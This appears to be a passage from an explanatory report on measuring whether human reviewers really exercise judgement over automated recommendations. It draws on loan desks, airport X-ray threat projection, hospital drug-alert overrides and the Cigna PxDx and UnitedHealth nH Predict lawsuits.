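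Tampering is a risk. One respondent in the survey described people changing records in bulk to meet performance targets and changing them back after an audit. An append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, would expose this because each change would appear as a new entry with its own timestamp. CHAP combines such a log with digital signatures and hashes, which are short codes computed from a record's contents. If anyone alters the contents, the code no longer matches.

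A bank that controls the whole log could still alter a record and recompute the codes. Sending each day's codes to an outside body, such as the bank's auditor, would make this detectable. But according to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a log can prove that nobody altered a record without establishing the fact that matters in law. For example, an unaltered entry reading "accepted" still shows only that someone accepted the recommendation.

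An unaltered record can still be false. Brandes rewrote an invented record so that a dissenting vote appeared as agreement, and the new version passed every check. Only a comparison with a second record, written by someone the decision-maker does not control, could have revealed the change. At the loan desk, the document store's access log could confirm whether anyone opened the letter. If the bank runs both systems, the log protects against a dishonest officer but not a dishonest bank, so an investigator should also look for records held outside the bank, such as the lender's confirmation of when it sent the letter.

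## Testing whether reviewers exercise judgement

The loan officer's bank can search its decision records for signs of rubber-stamping. The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to calculate, but a high rate doesn't show whether an officer is reviewing the files. If the system is wrong once in 200 applications, an officer who reads every file and catches every error accepts 99.5% of its recommendations, while an officer who reads nothing accepts 100%, a difference of about one decision a day at 200 applications a day.

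Researchers also use this figure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Eight of the studies measured how often participants agreed with the AI, but according to the review, that measure doesn't show whether they were right to agree.

### A ceiling on the catch rate

The acceptance rate becomes more useful once the bank knows how often the system is wrong. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *o* the share that officers override. As before, *c* is the catch rate and *u* is the share of right recommendations that officers override. Every override rejects either a wrong recommendation or a right one, so

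*o* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*u*.

The last term cannot be negative, which means that

*c* ≤ *o*/*e*.

Suppose the bank's officers handle 10,000 applications, 5% of the recommendations are wrong, and the officers override 1% of all recommendations. There are then 500 errors and 100 overrides. Even if every override corrected an error, the officers caught only 100 of the 500 errors, or 20%. If 40 of the overrides rejected sound recommendations, the officers caught 60 errors, or 12%.

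The calculation can reveal poor review but can't confirm that review is good, because the ceiling reaches 100% once officers override 5% of recommendations, even if they override the wrong ones. The bank should also calculate separate ceilings for approvals and declines, because frequent overrides of one could hide the fact that officers never override the other.

The bank should estimate the error rate from a random sample of recommendations, checked by people with enough time to do it properly. If it counted only the errors its officers had corrected, the officers would appear to have caught everything. If the checkers find 15 errors in 300 recommendations, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The ceiling is then between 12% and 33%, so officers miss most errors even at the top of that range.

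*Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is too strict for short periods. At one error in 200, the system would make no errors on more than a third of days. After 20 working days, however, the officer would have met about 20 errors, and a failure to override any of them would need explaining. The errors might have been impossible to find. If the applicant had never sent the letter about the repaid debt, reading the file closely would not have revealed the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* accordingly makes successful error detection depend partly on whether the errors are detectable.

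### Review times

The bank can also compare the time an officer spent on each application with a minimum reading time. To set the minimum, it could time several experienced officers as they read everything the decision requires in sample files as fast as they can, and take the fastest result. If the fastest officer needs 40 seconds to read a credit summary and a letter, an officer who accepted the recommendation four seconds after first opening the application had not read both.

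Different kinds of application need different minimum review times. An officer can reject a 16-year-old's application on the date of birth alone. She may also have read a file in the morning and returned after lunch to enter her decision, so the bank should add up the time from all her visits to the file.

Average review time is a poor basis for this test. An officer who spends six minutes on each of 30 applications and seven seconds on each of the other 170 averages about 60 seconds, even though 85% of her reviews would fall below a 40-second minimum. The share of reviews below the minimum is much more informative.

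A short enough review time can rule out a proper reading, but a long one doesn't prove that the officer read properly, because an officer who knows about the timer can wait before clicking.

The minimum can also show that the bank has made review impossible. If a competent officer needs three minutes for a typical application and the bank allows 2 minutes and 24 seconds, the schedule is at fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would not count a person without enough time as oversight, and recommends taking such decisions out of the approval queue. It proposes letting the machine act alone within preset limits and auditing samples afterwards. That suits reversible actions, such as temporarily blocking a suspicious internet address, better than declining a loan.

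### Easy and hard cases

People who exercise judgement usually treat hard cases differently from easy ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test themselves. They also came up with more selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades, tests with no marks or full marks, and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. A loan officer who spends the same 12 seconds on a simple application and on one with contradictory documents is probably not reviewing selectively.

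The bank needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how the officers behaved, such as the length of the file or the distance between the applicant's credit score and the cut-off. The distance is a bad choice if officers can see the score, because they could slow down and override a few recommendations near the cut-off without opening any files. Their decisions would then vary with difficulty even though they had assessed nothing.

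A better comparison is between files that contain a document contradicting the system's data and similar files that don't. If officers override 30% of recommendations with such a document and 2% without one, the document, or something that usually comes with it, is affecting their decisions. If they override 2% in both groups, they are either not reading the documents or giving them no weight. This is close to a direct test for rubber-stamping because it shows whether evidence in the file can change the decision.

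Difficulty can also make people defer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites research in which people who lacked expertise relied more on AI as the task became more complex. An officer who cannot make sense of a complicated file may spend ten minutes on it and then accept the recommendation. She needs training or a second opinion. An officer who accepts the same file in five seconds may instead need a smaller queue or a talk with her manager.

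### Deciding accepted cases again

None of these comparisons shows how many errors officers let through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the decisions in which people agreed with the system. The most convincing audit is a blind re-decision, in which another officer receives the file as it stood at the time, without the recommendation or the original decision, and decides the application.

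In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, officers accepted the recommendation in 9,900. The bank randomly selects 300 of these to be decided again, and the new decision differs in 18. A senior panel examines the 18 and concludes that the recommendation was wrong in 12, or 4% of the sample. Across all the acceptances, that suggests about 396 missed errors. If the panel also finds that 60 of the 100 overrides were justified, officers caught 60 of roughly 456 errors, a catch rate of 13%. Sampling error alone gives that rate a range of about 8% to 21%.

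Careful people disagree with each other too. If two officers working without the AI would differ on 5% of applications, a disagreement rate of 6% is poor evidence of rubber-stamping, which is why the bank needs the panel. But the panel never sees errors that the second officer repeated, so the true catch rate could be lower than 13%. The bank can check for this by sending the panel some of the files on which everyone agreed.

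Blind re-decision of 300 files takes 50 hours at ten minutes per file, before the panel meets. The ICO, in its audit toolkit, asks organisations to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerated error when they plan tests of a system. A bank should document the same details when it plans a blind re-decision test.

The results also go out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies how fraud departments can use random audits to decide which transactions to leave to software. A department learns late whether a transaction was fraudulent, often through disputes or investigations, and its own decisions affect which answers it ever learns. Deng proves that without an assumption about the cases still awaiting an answer, the same records could fit a current error rate of either 0% or 100%. His method therefore adds an allowance, fixed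 in advance, that grows with the age of the evidence.

In Deng's simulations on fraud data, sparse auditing delayed any decision to automate, while intensive auditing eventually added to the analysts' workload. A bank that audits its loan officers faces the same trade-off, because officers cannot work on new applications while they re-decide old ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A bank that tests its officers only in the month after it introduces a system could miss such a change.

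### Seeded cases and airport X-rays

A deployer can measure a catch rate directly with seeded cases, which carry recommendations it knows to be wrong. Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, a system that inserts images of guns and other threats into X-rays of real bags and records how screeners respond. At many airports today, a screener who scores too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine.

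The largest body of evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to insert a false threat into the images of 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the button to report a threat, the system immediately showed whether it had inserted one.

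Buser and colleagues first asked how many tests it takes to tell screeners apart. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. In the first half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 tests per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 357. By the last half-year these figures had risen to 189 and 728, because most screeners now caught nearly everything, so their scores differed little. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. Where a score has consequences for the screener, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 tests.

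If 1% of the loan officer's queue were test cases, she would see two a day. Reaching 93 would take about nine weeks, and reaching 324 more than seven months. A bank could need quite different numbers, depending on how much its officers vary and how hard the test cases are, but a few tests will not be enough to justify disciplining anyone.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The odds of finding a real item rose by almost half for each standard deviation in a screener's score on the projected images. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average, than of the projected ones. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch can therefore be a fair guide to who is better at finding errors, but can overstate how many they find in ordinary work.

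#### Building the test cases

One reason for the gap may be that some of the projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. They found that 34% showed a visible artefact, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag or suitcase.

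If the bank's test cases contain obvious errors, such as an impossible income or a letter in the wrong typeface, officers might learn to spot these and accept everything else. The bank can reduce this risk by building test cases from old applications whose correct answer it has since established. It can change the personal details and attach a wrong recommendation of a kind the system really makes. It should retire cases regularly, starting with those that nearly everyone catches.

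The file given to the reviewer must contain the evidence that reveals the error, so that missing information can't explain why a reviewer misses it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this rule in an experiment in which language models, not people, audit restaurant recommendations. In each of the 19 tasks, an option breaks exactly one of the user's requirements, and the evidence includes a customer review that exposes the problem.

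Seeded cases must never harm a real applicant. The bank's software has to stop the decision before a letter goes out, and the bank should not attach wrong recommendations to live applications. A related optional measure in the ICO's toolkit is to give deliberately misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. This tests whether she will stand by a justified override, which is a different skill from noticing an error.

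Seeding may also change the behaviour it measures. Airports use projected threats partly to keep screeners alert, because real ones are rare. If the loan system makes one real error a day in the officer's queue and the bank adds two more, she sees three times as many errors as before. That may make her more careful, which is good for applicants. But the bank cannot assume that she was equally careful before the tests began, which matters because an investigator may be examining a decision from that period.

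#### Twelve out of sixty

Suppose an officer catches 12 of 60 seeded errors. Her catch rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. She almost certainly misses most errors of this kind, but the bank cannot tell whether she catches an eighth of them or nearly a third. If ten similar officers together catch 120 of 600, the interval for the group is 17% to 23%.

Comparisons between officers are much less certain. A colleague who catches 20 of 60 scores 13 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 29 points, so the two officers may be equally good. If all 40 officers in a department had a true catch rate of 20%, about one would catch six or fewer out of 60 by chance. A manager who reprimanded the lowest scorer would probably be reprimanding someone for bad luck. For baggage screeners, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener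 Performance* likewise recommends pooling data to get a large enough sample, and using many threat items that represent what screeners should find.

### Telling wrong recommendations from right ones

An officer can get a perfect catch rate by overriding everything. To detect this, the bank must also include test cases with correct recommendations and count how many she overrides. Buser and colleagues could not make the equivalent count for airport screeners because the airport's system kept only totals of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for good reasons, such as an oversized bottle.

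Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression that the recommendation is wrong, and that she overrides when the impression is strong enough. Wrong recommendations produce stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

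*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*u*).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For an officer who overrides 20% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones, *z*(0.20) is −0.84 and *z*(0.02) is −2.05, so *d*′ is about 1.2. If she overrides 20% of both, *d*′ is 0, and she would do as well by rolling a five-sided die. The following table applies this to the 10,000 applications, of which 500 have wrong recommendations:

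| Officers' behaviour | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about overriding | 100 (20%) | 190 (2%) | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| Readier to override | 250 (50%) | about 1,070 (11%) | 13.2% | 1.2 |
| Overriding at random | 100 (20%) | 1,900 (20%) | 20% | 0 |

Officers who override at random have the highest override rate but cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The cautious officers and those readier to override can tell them apart equally well, but they require different amounts of evidence before they act. Which group serves the bank better depends on the harm an error does. Catching 150 more errors means about 880 more mistaken overrides, which may be worthwhile if a mistaken override results in an unnecessary phone call to an applicant, but not if it results in a bad loan.

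The distinction also helps in evaluating changes to the software. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to the paper, the improvement is not evidence that participants became better at telling correct from incorrect advice. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy could mistake greater willingness to follow the system for better judgement.

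Small samples affect *d*′ even more than they affect the catch rate. If the officer overrides 12 of 60 wrong recommendations and two of 100 right ones, the 95% interval for *d*′ runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.9. If she overrides none of the right ones, the formula gives infinity, so analysts usually add half a case to each count.

### Two ratios that need a first judgement

An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have abandoned her own correct view, or she may have been going to make the same mistake without it. Neither the catch rate nor *d*′ distinguishes these cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that do, provided the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the advice.

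*Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which the reviewer kept her answer when her first judgement was right and the AI was wrong.

Among cases in which the reviewer's first judgement was wrong and the AI was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which the reviewer switched to the AI's answer.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a reviewer who always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's would score 1 on each. The ratios leave out cases where the reviewer's first judgement matched the advice. If the officer first decides to decline, the system recommends declining, and she still declines, nobody can tell whether the recommendation influenced her final decision.

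Suppose the officer who caught 12 of 60 seeded errors had been right at first in 40 of the 60 cases, and all 12 catches came from those 40. Her relative self-reliance would be 12 out of 40, or 30%. In 28 cases she gave up a correct answer, so the bank should find out why she defers. In the other 20 she never had a correct answer, so it should look at her training and the information on her screen. The wrong decline in the full decision record is the first kind of error, because she had initially chosen to approve.

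Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Without explanations, participants kept their correct first answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's correct answer only 30% of the time when their own was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the rate of switching to its correct answers to 39%, while the rate of keeping correct first answers barely changed, at 69%. These participants erred mainly by ignoring good advice, which a deployer worried only about rubber-stamping would have missed.

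The ratios need more data than they seem to. Participants judged about 55% of the reviews correctly on their own, so each probably had only four or five cases that counted towards relative self-reliance. An officer who usually agrees with the system from the start will have few usable cases even after a year. Seeded cases help because the bank can choose errors that most officers would avoid when working alone.

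*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis. It separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell cases apart, and compares their performance with the best result anyone could achieve by combining the person's predictions with the AI's. This comparison is fairer to reviewers when the evidence is unclear. If the AI is right in nine out of ten cases of a certain kind and nothing in the file identifies the tenth, the officer should follow it every time. Relative self-reliance would still count following the AI in the tenth case against her if her first answer had happened to be right.

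### Quotas and unknown answers

Any of these measures can stop working when a manager turns it into a target. Suppose the bank reads that its officers should override about 5% of recommendations, because 5% are wrong, and makes that a quota. An officer can meet it by overriding every twentieth recommendation. Over 10,000 applications she would correct about 25 errors and reject 475 sound recommendations. The ceiling on the catch rate would rise to 100%, so the bank would lose the warning sign that is easiest to check while its decisions got worse.

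*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests judging human review by the quality of overrides, by how often reviewers escalate cases or report near misses, and by later analysis of whether reviewers could change the outcome. The quality of overrides is harder to fake than their number, because someone has to examine the overridden cases. If a manager sets a target number of escalations, reviewers can inflate the count just as they can with overrides.

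Either reliance ratio is also easy to manipulate on its own. An officer who never changes her first answer has a relative self-reliance of 100%, and one who enters an arbitrary first answer and then copies the system has a relative AI reliance of 100%. Each scores zero on the other ratio, so the bank should always report the two together.

Officers may warn each other about seeded cases, particularly if the bank links the results to pay. It helps to change the cases frequently, and officers have less reason to cheat if the bank uses the results to improve workloads and training before using them against anyone. The bank can also compare the catch rate on seeded cases with the catch rate on real errors found through blind re-decision. If officers catch 80% of planted errors but only 15% of comparable real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the tests.

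Seeded cases depend on the bank knowing the right answer, and for declined applicants it often never finds out. Langer and colleagues also point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so two auditors could disagree about whether a recommendation was wrong. In such cases the bank can measure how often officers disagree with an independent panel, but it should report the result as disagreement rather than error.

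Cases with a settled answer are often the easy ones, so tests restricted to them can miss poor judgement. Listing a repaid debt as unpaid is clearly a mistake, but whether a self-employed applicant's income is stable enough is a matter of judgement. Officers who are good at catching factual errors may still be poor at judging whether an income is stable.

### From a pattern to one decision

A catch rate of 20% can come from different working habits. One officer might read every file but recognise only a fifth of the errors. Another might read two files in five and recognise half of the errors in those. Three-quarters of the errors the second officer accepted would be in files she had not read. An investigator who knew her habits exactly and assumed she hadn't read the file behind a particular complaint would therefore be wrong one time in four.

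Evidence from the decision itself should therefore usually count for more than the officer's general record. If the log shows that she opened the repayment letter and first chose to approve the loan, her habit of skipping letters on other days matters little. A good record does not clear her either. Like the hiring managers in the ICO's recruitment study, an officer who catches 90% of seeded errors can still have accepted the recommendation on this application without checking it, at the end of a long shift.

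Patterns are most useful for checking what people say about their habits. If the officer tells an investigator that she always opens the letters, but the document store shows that she opened them in 3% of applications, her account of this application is doubtful. If the bank claims that its officers assess every application, but most of their acceptances took less than the minimum reading time, the bank's claim is doubtful too.

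The bank can also test how hard the error was to catch. It can disguise the application and put it in the queues of 40 other officers, with the same recommendation and time limit. If 35 of them accept the wrong recommendation to decline, her mistake was ordinary, and the investigator should check the screen, the workload and the system before examining her conduct. If 35 catch the error, the investigator still has to find out what was different about her that afternoon.

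## Override records in hospitals and health insurance

Hospitals have logged overrides for decades, so there is evidence from practice about what an investigator can learn from such records. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and displays an alert if it finds a problem. Many of these systems apply fixed rules and contain no AI, but the doctor, like the loan officer, can accept or override the recommendation.

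### Alerts and reason codes

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. Their software had about 5,000 rules on drugs that interact, and it sorted alerts into three levels:

- Level 1 alerts warn of a life-threatening interaction, and the prescriber must drop one of the drugs to continue.
- Level 2 alerts warn of likely serious injury, and the prescriber can cancel the order or override the alert.
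- Level 3 alerts warn of something less serious and do not interrupt the prescriber.

To override a level 2 alert, the prescriber had to pick a reason code. The prescriber could promise follow-up tests ("will monitor as recommended") or a change of dose, or could state that the patient had taken both drugs before without trouble or that no other drug was suitable. The last choice, "other", came with a box for free text.

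Over three years, prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 such alerts. Slight and colleagues randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. A panel of physicians and pharmacists first sorted these by drug combination and counted an override as inappropriate if the combination carried a serious risk, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. By this standard, 338 of the overrides (68%) were appropriate. A pharmacist then read the charts for those cases to see whether prescribers had done what they reported in their reason codes.

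Even the heaviest overriders were right about two-thirds of the time, but 37 of the 62 had made at least three inappropriate overrides out of eight. The 68% also depends as much on the alerts as on the prescribers. Someone who overrode every alert without reading it would get a similar score if about two-thirds of the alerts were safe to override. The panel's method could also err in the other direction, because it counted doctors as wrong even if they had carefully weighed a risky combination for a particular patient.

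The chart review is more troubling because prescribers did the monitoring in only 43 (36%) of the 121 appropriate overrides for which they had chosen "will monitor as recommended". Despite their experience, staff physicians carried out the intended action in about 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with about 75% for the other prescribers.

In another 80 cases the prescriber chose "other" and left the text box empty. The charts contained a possible reason for 70 of these overrides, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. The doctor may have had a different reason, but in this study the charts supported overrides with an empty box more often than those with the most common code. An investigator who finds "will monitor" in a log should check whether anyone ordered the test.

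### What a high override rate means

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of this kind. Override rates ran from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ran from 29% to 100%. The two did not move together, as five of the results show:

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
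|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies, outpatients | 68.8% | 100% |
| Doses, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Several kinds, academic medical centre | 96.2% | 84.5% |
| Doses for patients with poor kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Drug interactions, intensive care | about 87% | 0% |

Doctors at the academic medical centre overrode nearly every alert, and their overrides were usually right. Those who received the kidney alerts overrode fewer, but were usually wrong when they did. A manager who investigated the group with the higher override rate would therefore have picked the doctors whose overrides were usually right.

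In most of the studies that reported their methods, pharmacists or physicians compared overrides with published guidelines. Pairs of raters agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so they applied their criteria consistently. But the criteria could still be wrong, and they differed between studies. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, which is hard to attribute to differences between doctors alone.

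Some overrides hurt patients. Poly and colleagues list an increase in adverse drug events from inappropriate overrides in all five of the studies that looked at harm.

Poor alerts explain many of the high override rates. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 cases involving 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose these alerts because they expected them to be poor, so the figure does not apply to alerts in general. Doctors did not override the alert in 182 of the cases, but at least 154 of those alerts must have been irrelevant, and an override log would not include them.

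A doctor who was always right would override almost 93% of alerts like that. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason was again "will monitor as recommended". One can't say whether the 92% rate was close to ideal or dangerous without knowing how many of the alerts mattered.

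### When the AI agrees with the doctor

A drug alert appears only when the software flags a possible problem. An AI system that reads scans or suggests diagnoses produces a result for every case, including the many in which its result matches the doctor's. The concern with these systems is that doctors will accept their results too readily. The mammogram and heart-sound experiments found that doctors sometimes give up correct answers when an AI system's answer differs from theirs, but harm is also possible when the answers match.

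*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which clinicians tended to accept an AI system's agreement uncritically. This results in "false confirmation", where the doctor and the system are both wrong and the doctor stops looking. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that it occurs in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. Explaining the AI's reasoning did not meaningfully reduce the tendency to accept its agreement uncritically.

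The top of that range seems too high for a useful system. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. For both to be wrong in 30% of cases, each would have to be wrong about 55% of the time, which is worse than chance. Even 5% requires each to be wrong about 22% of the time. Higher rates become plausible if both tend to err on the same cases, for instance because a scan is blurred.

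When a doctor and an AI agree on a wrong answer (false confirmation), the record contains no override or reason code, and the measure of relative self-reliance does not count the case either. A hospital has to audit cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed to find these errors.

### Audit trails in malpractice suits

An electronic health record also keeps an audit trail, an automatic log of who opened or changed which part of a patient's chart, and when. If a patient sues, her lawyer can ask for the audit trail and compare it with the doctor's notes and testimony. For example, the doctor may have written that he reviewed the blood results before prescribing, but the audit trail has no record of anyone opening them until the next day.

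Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and overrides the interaction alert with the reason "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues allowed three weeks for the clotting test that warfarin patients need. If the patient has a serious bleed a month later and nobody has ordered the test, the override record is evidence that the doctor saw the warning, named the right precaution and did not take it. The same records could help a doctor who had opened a recent clotting result just before overriding the alert.

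In US federal courts, a party can obtain material only if it is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and the party asking must show relevance first. Many malpractice suits are heard in state courts, which have their own rules, but in any court a request for the log of one prescription is easier to defend than a request for every override the doctor ever made.

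The audit trail is evidence of what the doctor did, but the court must still decide whether the doctor's conduct was good enough. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes the test for a radiologist as whether they used the knowledge, skill and judgement expected of a reasonably prudent radiologist in similar circumstances. US law applies this test whether or not the doctor used AI. A doctor therefore cannot defend a decision merely by showing that the AI recommended it, and rejecting the AI's advice is not in itself negligent.

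Rejecting an AI recommendation may be riskier when the AI turns out to have been right. Mock-jury studies suggest that jurors are harder on a radiologist who missed something the AI had flagged. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that simple facts such as a system's false positive rate can strongly influence jurors. A hospital should therefore keep a record of the error rates of the version its doctors were using, because a radiologist has a much better explanation for dismissing a flag if the system often raised false alarms than if it rarely did.

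The standard can also shift as the systems improve. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that if a system demonstrably reduces errors in a clinical task, a doctor who unjustifiably declines to use it fails in their professional responsibility. Their argument concerns medical ethics, but Price, Gerke and Cohen expected the law to move in the same direction.

Hospitals can also be liable. Software companies have faced little liability so far, and Sheppard expects them to be well placed to protect themselves, which leaves practitioners "holding the bag". This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although here responsibility falls on practitioners through malpractice law as well as public perception.

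### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

A doctor who works for a health insurer may have only a claim on a screen, whereas the doctor in a malpractice case usually has a patient to examine. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims for certain tests and treatments. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the treatment on the claim with the patient's diagnosis. Cigna pays the claim if the two match its list and otherwise sends it to a medical director, a doctor it employs. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files.

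According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and one had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

The doctors could have spent much longer than the 1.2-second average on only a small share of the claims. At that average, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, which is enough to spend a full minute on 6,000 claims, or 2%, if the rest got no time at all.

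One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

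Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. On its website, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically and involves no algorithms or AI. It also says that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

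Whether matching codes counts as AI matters little for who made the decision, though Cigna may well be right that it does not. If a doctor signs whatever the software produces, the doctor's causal share is close to zero, however simple the software is. The 94% figure does not support Cigna's case either, since the dispute is about the other 6%.

Cigna makes its better argument in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. If the policy covers a test only for listed diagnoses, a quick check of the code might be all the assessment a claim needs. Van Terheyden's claim is a counterexample, because the evidence that his test was necessary was in his medical record and could not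 be found by comparing codes.

### Where the Cigna suit stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits. It allowed some of the patients to continue with claims that Cigna breached its duty to follow the terms of its plans under ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits, and that it violated California's unfair competition law.

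Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The court held that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm make the decision merely because a medical director "pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

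At that stage, the court had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so it has interpreted the plan's wording but has not decided whether Cigna's doctors worked as alleged.

Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lost these claims because the court accepted that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that there were no such letters for those three. The patients had no evidence to the contrary.

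By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the patients file their argument for a class action on 29 October 2026, with further briefs until March 2027. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. A second suit over PxDx, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

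### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Another proposed class action accuses UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth of using an AI program, nH Predict, to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay, such as a period in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining legal claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with it. As in the Cigna case, much of the remaining lawsuit depends on a promise to patients about who would decide.

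Cigna accepts that its software picks out claims for denial but argues that doctors then review them. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions at all, calling the idea a "faulty premise". In UnitedHealth's case, the patients therefore have to establish what part the program played before anyone can ask whether the doctors' review was adequate.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, left that dispute for later but ruled on the records the patients can have:

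| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who recommend on such care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
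| Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| Projected savings on such care from buying naviHealth | Its general revenue, profits and value |

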